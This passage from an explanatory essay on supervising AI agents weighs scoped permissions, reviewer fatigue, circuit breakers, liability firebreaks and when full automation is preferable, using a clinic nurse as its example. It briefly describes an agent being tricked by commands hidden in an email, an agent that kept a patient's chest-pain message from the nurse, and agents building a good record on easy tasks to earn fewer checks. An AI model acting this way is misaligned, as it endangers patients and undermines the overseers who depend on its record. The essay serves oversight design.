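*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes setting an agent's permissions according to how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For riskier work, it would get permission for one task, sometimes only after a person approves, and lose it when the task ends. If it passed part of the job to a second agent, it could hand over only the access that part required. These restrictions limit the damage if someone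 tricks the agent, for instance with commands hidden in an email.

GitLab, which makes software for developers, gives companies similar advice and adds that they should write down in advance where each agent must stop and hand back to a person. It compares this to how spacecraft engineers decide, long before launch, which choices the craft can make while out of contact with the ground.

Neither source tests its advice. The claim that an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have hardly needs testing. It is less certain that organisations set permissions correctly, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and the outage at Amazon suggest.

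Limits also work much better against harmful actions than against harmful inaction. A spending cap would not have helped the man whose message about chest pain the agent kept instead of passing it to the nurse. The clinic could add a fixed rule that sends the nurse every message containing the words "chest pain", but it would miss the message from the patient who wrote of "a tight feeling across my chest".

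### Time for review and a named owner

The audit and the approvals both take time, and a nurse who has to fit them in between vaccinations will often skip them. In the 1993 flight simulation, people who had no other task caught nearly all of the software's failures. This is a fairly good argument for giving her a separate period for review. Mackworth found that a half-hour break also restored people's performance.

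Another tested option is to return the work to a person for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a similar flight simulation and had some participants take over the automated gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterward, these participants caught significantly more of the software's failures than those who never took over. At the clinic, the nurse might handle all incoming messages herself for an hour each week. The practice may also slow any decline in her skills, but patients would wait longer for a reply during that hour.

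Someone also has to decide what happens when an audit goes badly. GitLab recommends that one named person, rather than a team or a role, remain accountable for each workflow's results. This would have helped the daughter who asked why nobody had seen her father's message. But if the clinic names the nurse, who can't change the threshold or her own workload, it will only have decided in advance whom to blame. The clinic should instead name someone who can change both and switch the agent off.

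The power to stop the agent is also of little use if the clinic can't function without it. The owner needs staff who can take over the messages, and an occasional day without the agent would show whether they can. It also helps to decide beforehand what would trigger a stop, such as three missed urgent messages in a month's audit, because waiting another week will seem reasonable at the time. The argument for naming an owner is that problems without one tend to stay unsolved, but GitLab offers no evidence that doing so reduces errors.

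### Two design proposals from 2026

Mitchell and colleagues list many of these remedies together. Developers would build in moments of deliberate effort, such as asking a supervisor, before she approves something risky, what evidence would change her mind. They would also group related actions so she could judge them together. Employers would provide breaks, rotate staff, and assign reviews only to people who don't benefit from approval. Several of these measures, including breaks, audits and planted errors, work even when the supervisor's judgment has already slipped.

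Mitchell and colleagues' most speculative idea is to monitor the supervisor. Software could raise an alarm if her reviews got shorter while her approval rate stayed the same, or if she stopped asking for more information when the stakes rose. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data against her. She could also defeat the monitoring by leaving each draft open for a minute while she did something else.

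Tomašev and colleagues of Google DeepMind are more concerned with long chains in which agents delegate to other agents. They would split a job until software or a person could verify each piece, and let agents with good records work with fewer checks. If an agent's record suddenly worsened, an automatic circuit breaker would cancel its permissions. At certain points in a chain, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that followed or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. An agent can't pay compensation, so a company would have to agree to pay it.

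One proposal is to vary the effort demanded of supervisors. Routine steps would go through without a prompt, while uncertain ones would require the supervisor to write a justification. This should reduce approval fatigue, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, so its confident mistakes would get the least scrutiny.

Both papers are proposals without experiments of their own, and the evidence for their parts varies a great deal.

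| Measure | Proposed by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Mitchell and colleagues | Experiments with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Mitchell and colleagues | Airport use and laboratory searches, not supervision of agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Mitchell and colleagues | Older experiments with clocks and gauges |
| Alarms based on the supervisor's behaviour | Mitchell and colleagues | No test as a safeguard for agents |
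| Narrow, temporary permissions | Tomašev and colleagues | Established practice in computer security |
| More freedom for agents with good records | Tomašev and colleagues | No test; agents could build a record on easy tasks |
| Liability firebreaks | Tomašev and colleagues | No test |

Nobody seems to have tested either package as a whole. The measures might interfere with one another, because a nurse who has to decide first, justify her approvals and watch for planted errors has less time for each message.

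### When full automation is the better choice

Some decisions may be better made without a human supervisor. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combinations did beat people working alone, and an employer may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that adding a human reviewer can only help.

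A reviewer can turn right answers into wrong ones as well as the reverse. Let p be the agent's error rate, q the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review makes the results more accurate only if

pq > (1 − p)f.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and that the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 3% of its right answers. Her corrections add 2 percentage points to accuracy and her mistakes subtract 2.85, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%, and the clinic has also paid for her time. Her review is still well worth having if the errors she corrects are much more serious than the ones she introduces, say ten times as harmful.

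Nominal supervision can also create a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for the errors of a system they barely control. A receptionist who clicks "approve" on every appointment reminder may get the blame for an error, whereas the manager would clearly be responsible if the clinic had openly automated the reminders.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He would keep some checkpoints where people rarely intervene, because an audit or clear accountability may require them. MongoDB sells to businesses that are automating, but the test is fair. An employer can apply it by counting how often a reviewer changes an outcome for the better.

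Full automation is easiest to defend when mistakes are small and reversible, the people affected can reach someone with the power to correct a mistake, and somebody audits the results. Firing an employee doesn't meet the first condition, and California has ruled out fully automating that decision. Sending reminders and answering questions about opening hours are suitable for full automation. If the clinic stopped asking its nurse to approve such routine drafts, she would have more time to review the ones that might harm someone.
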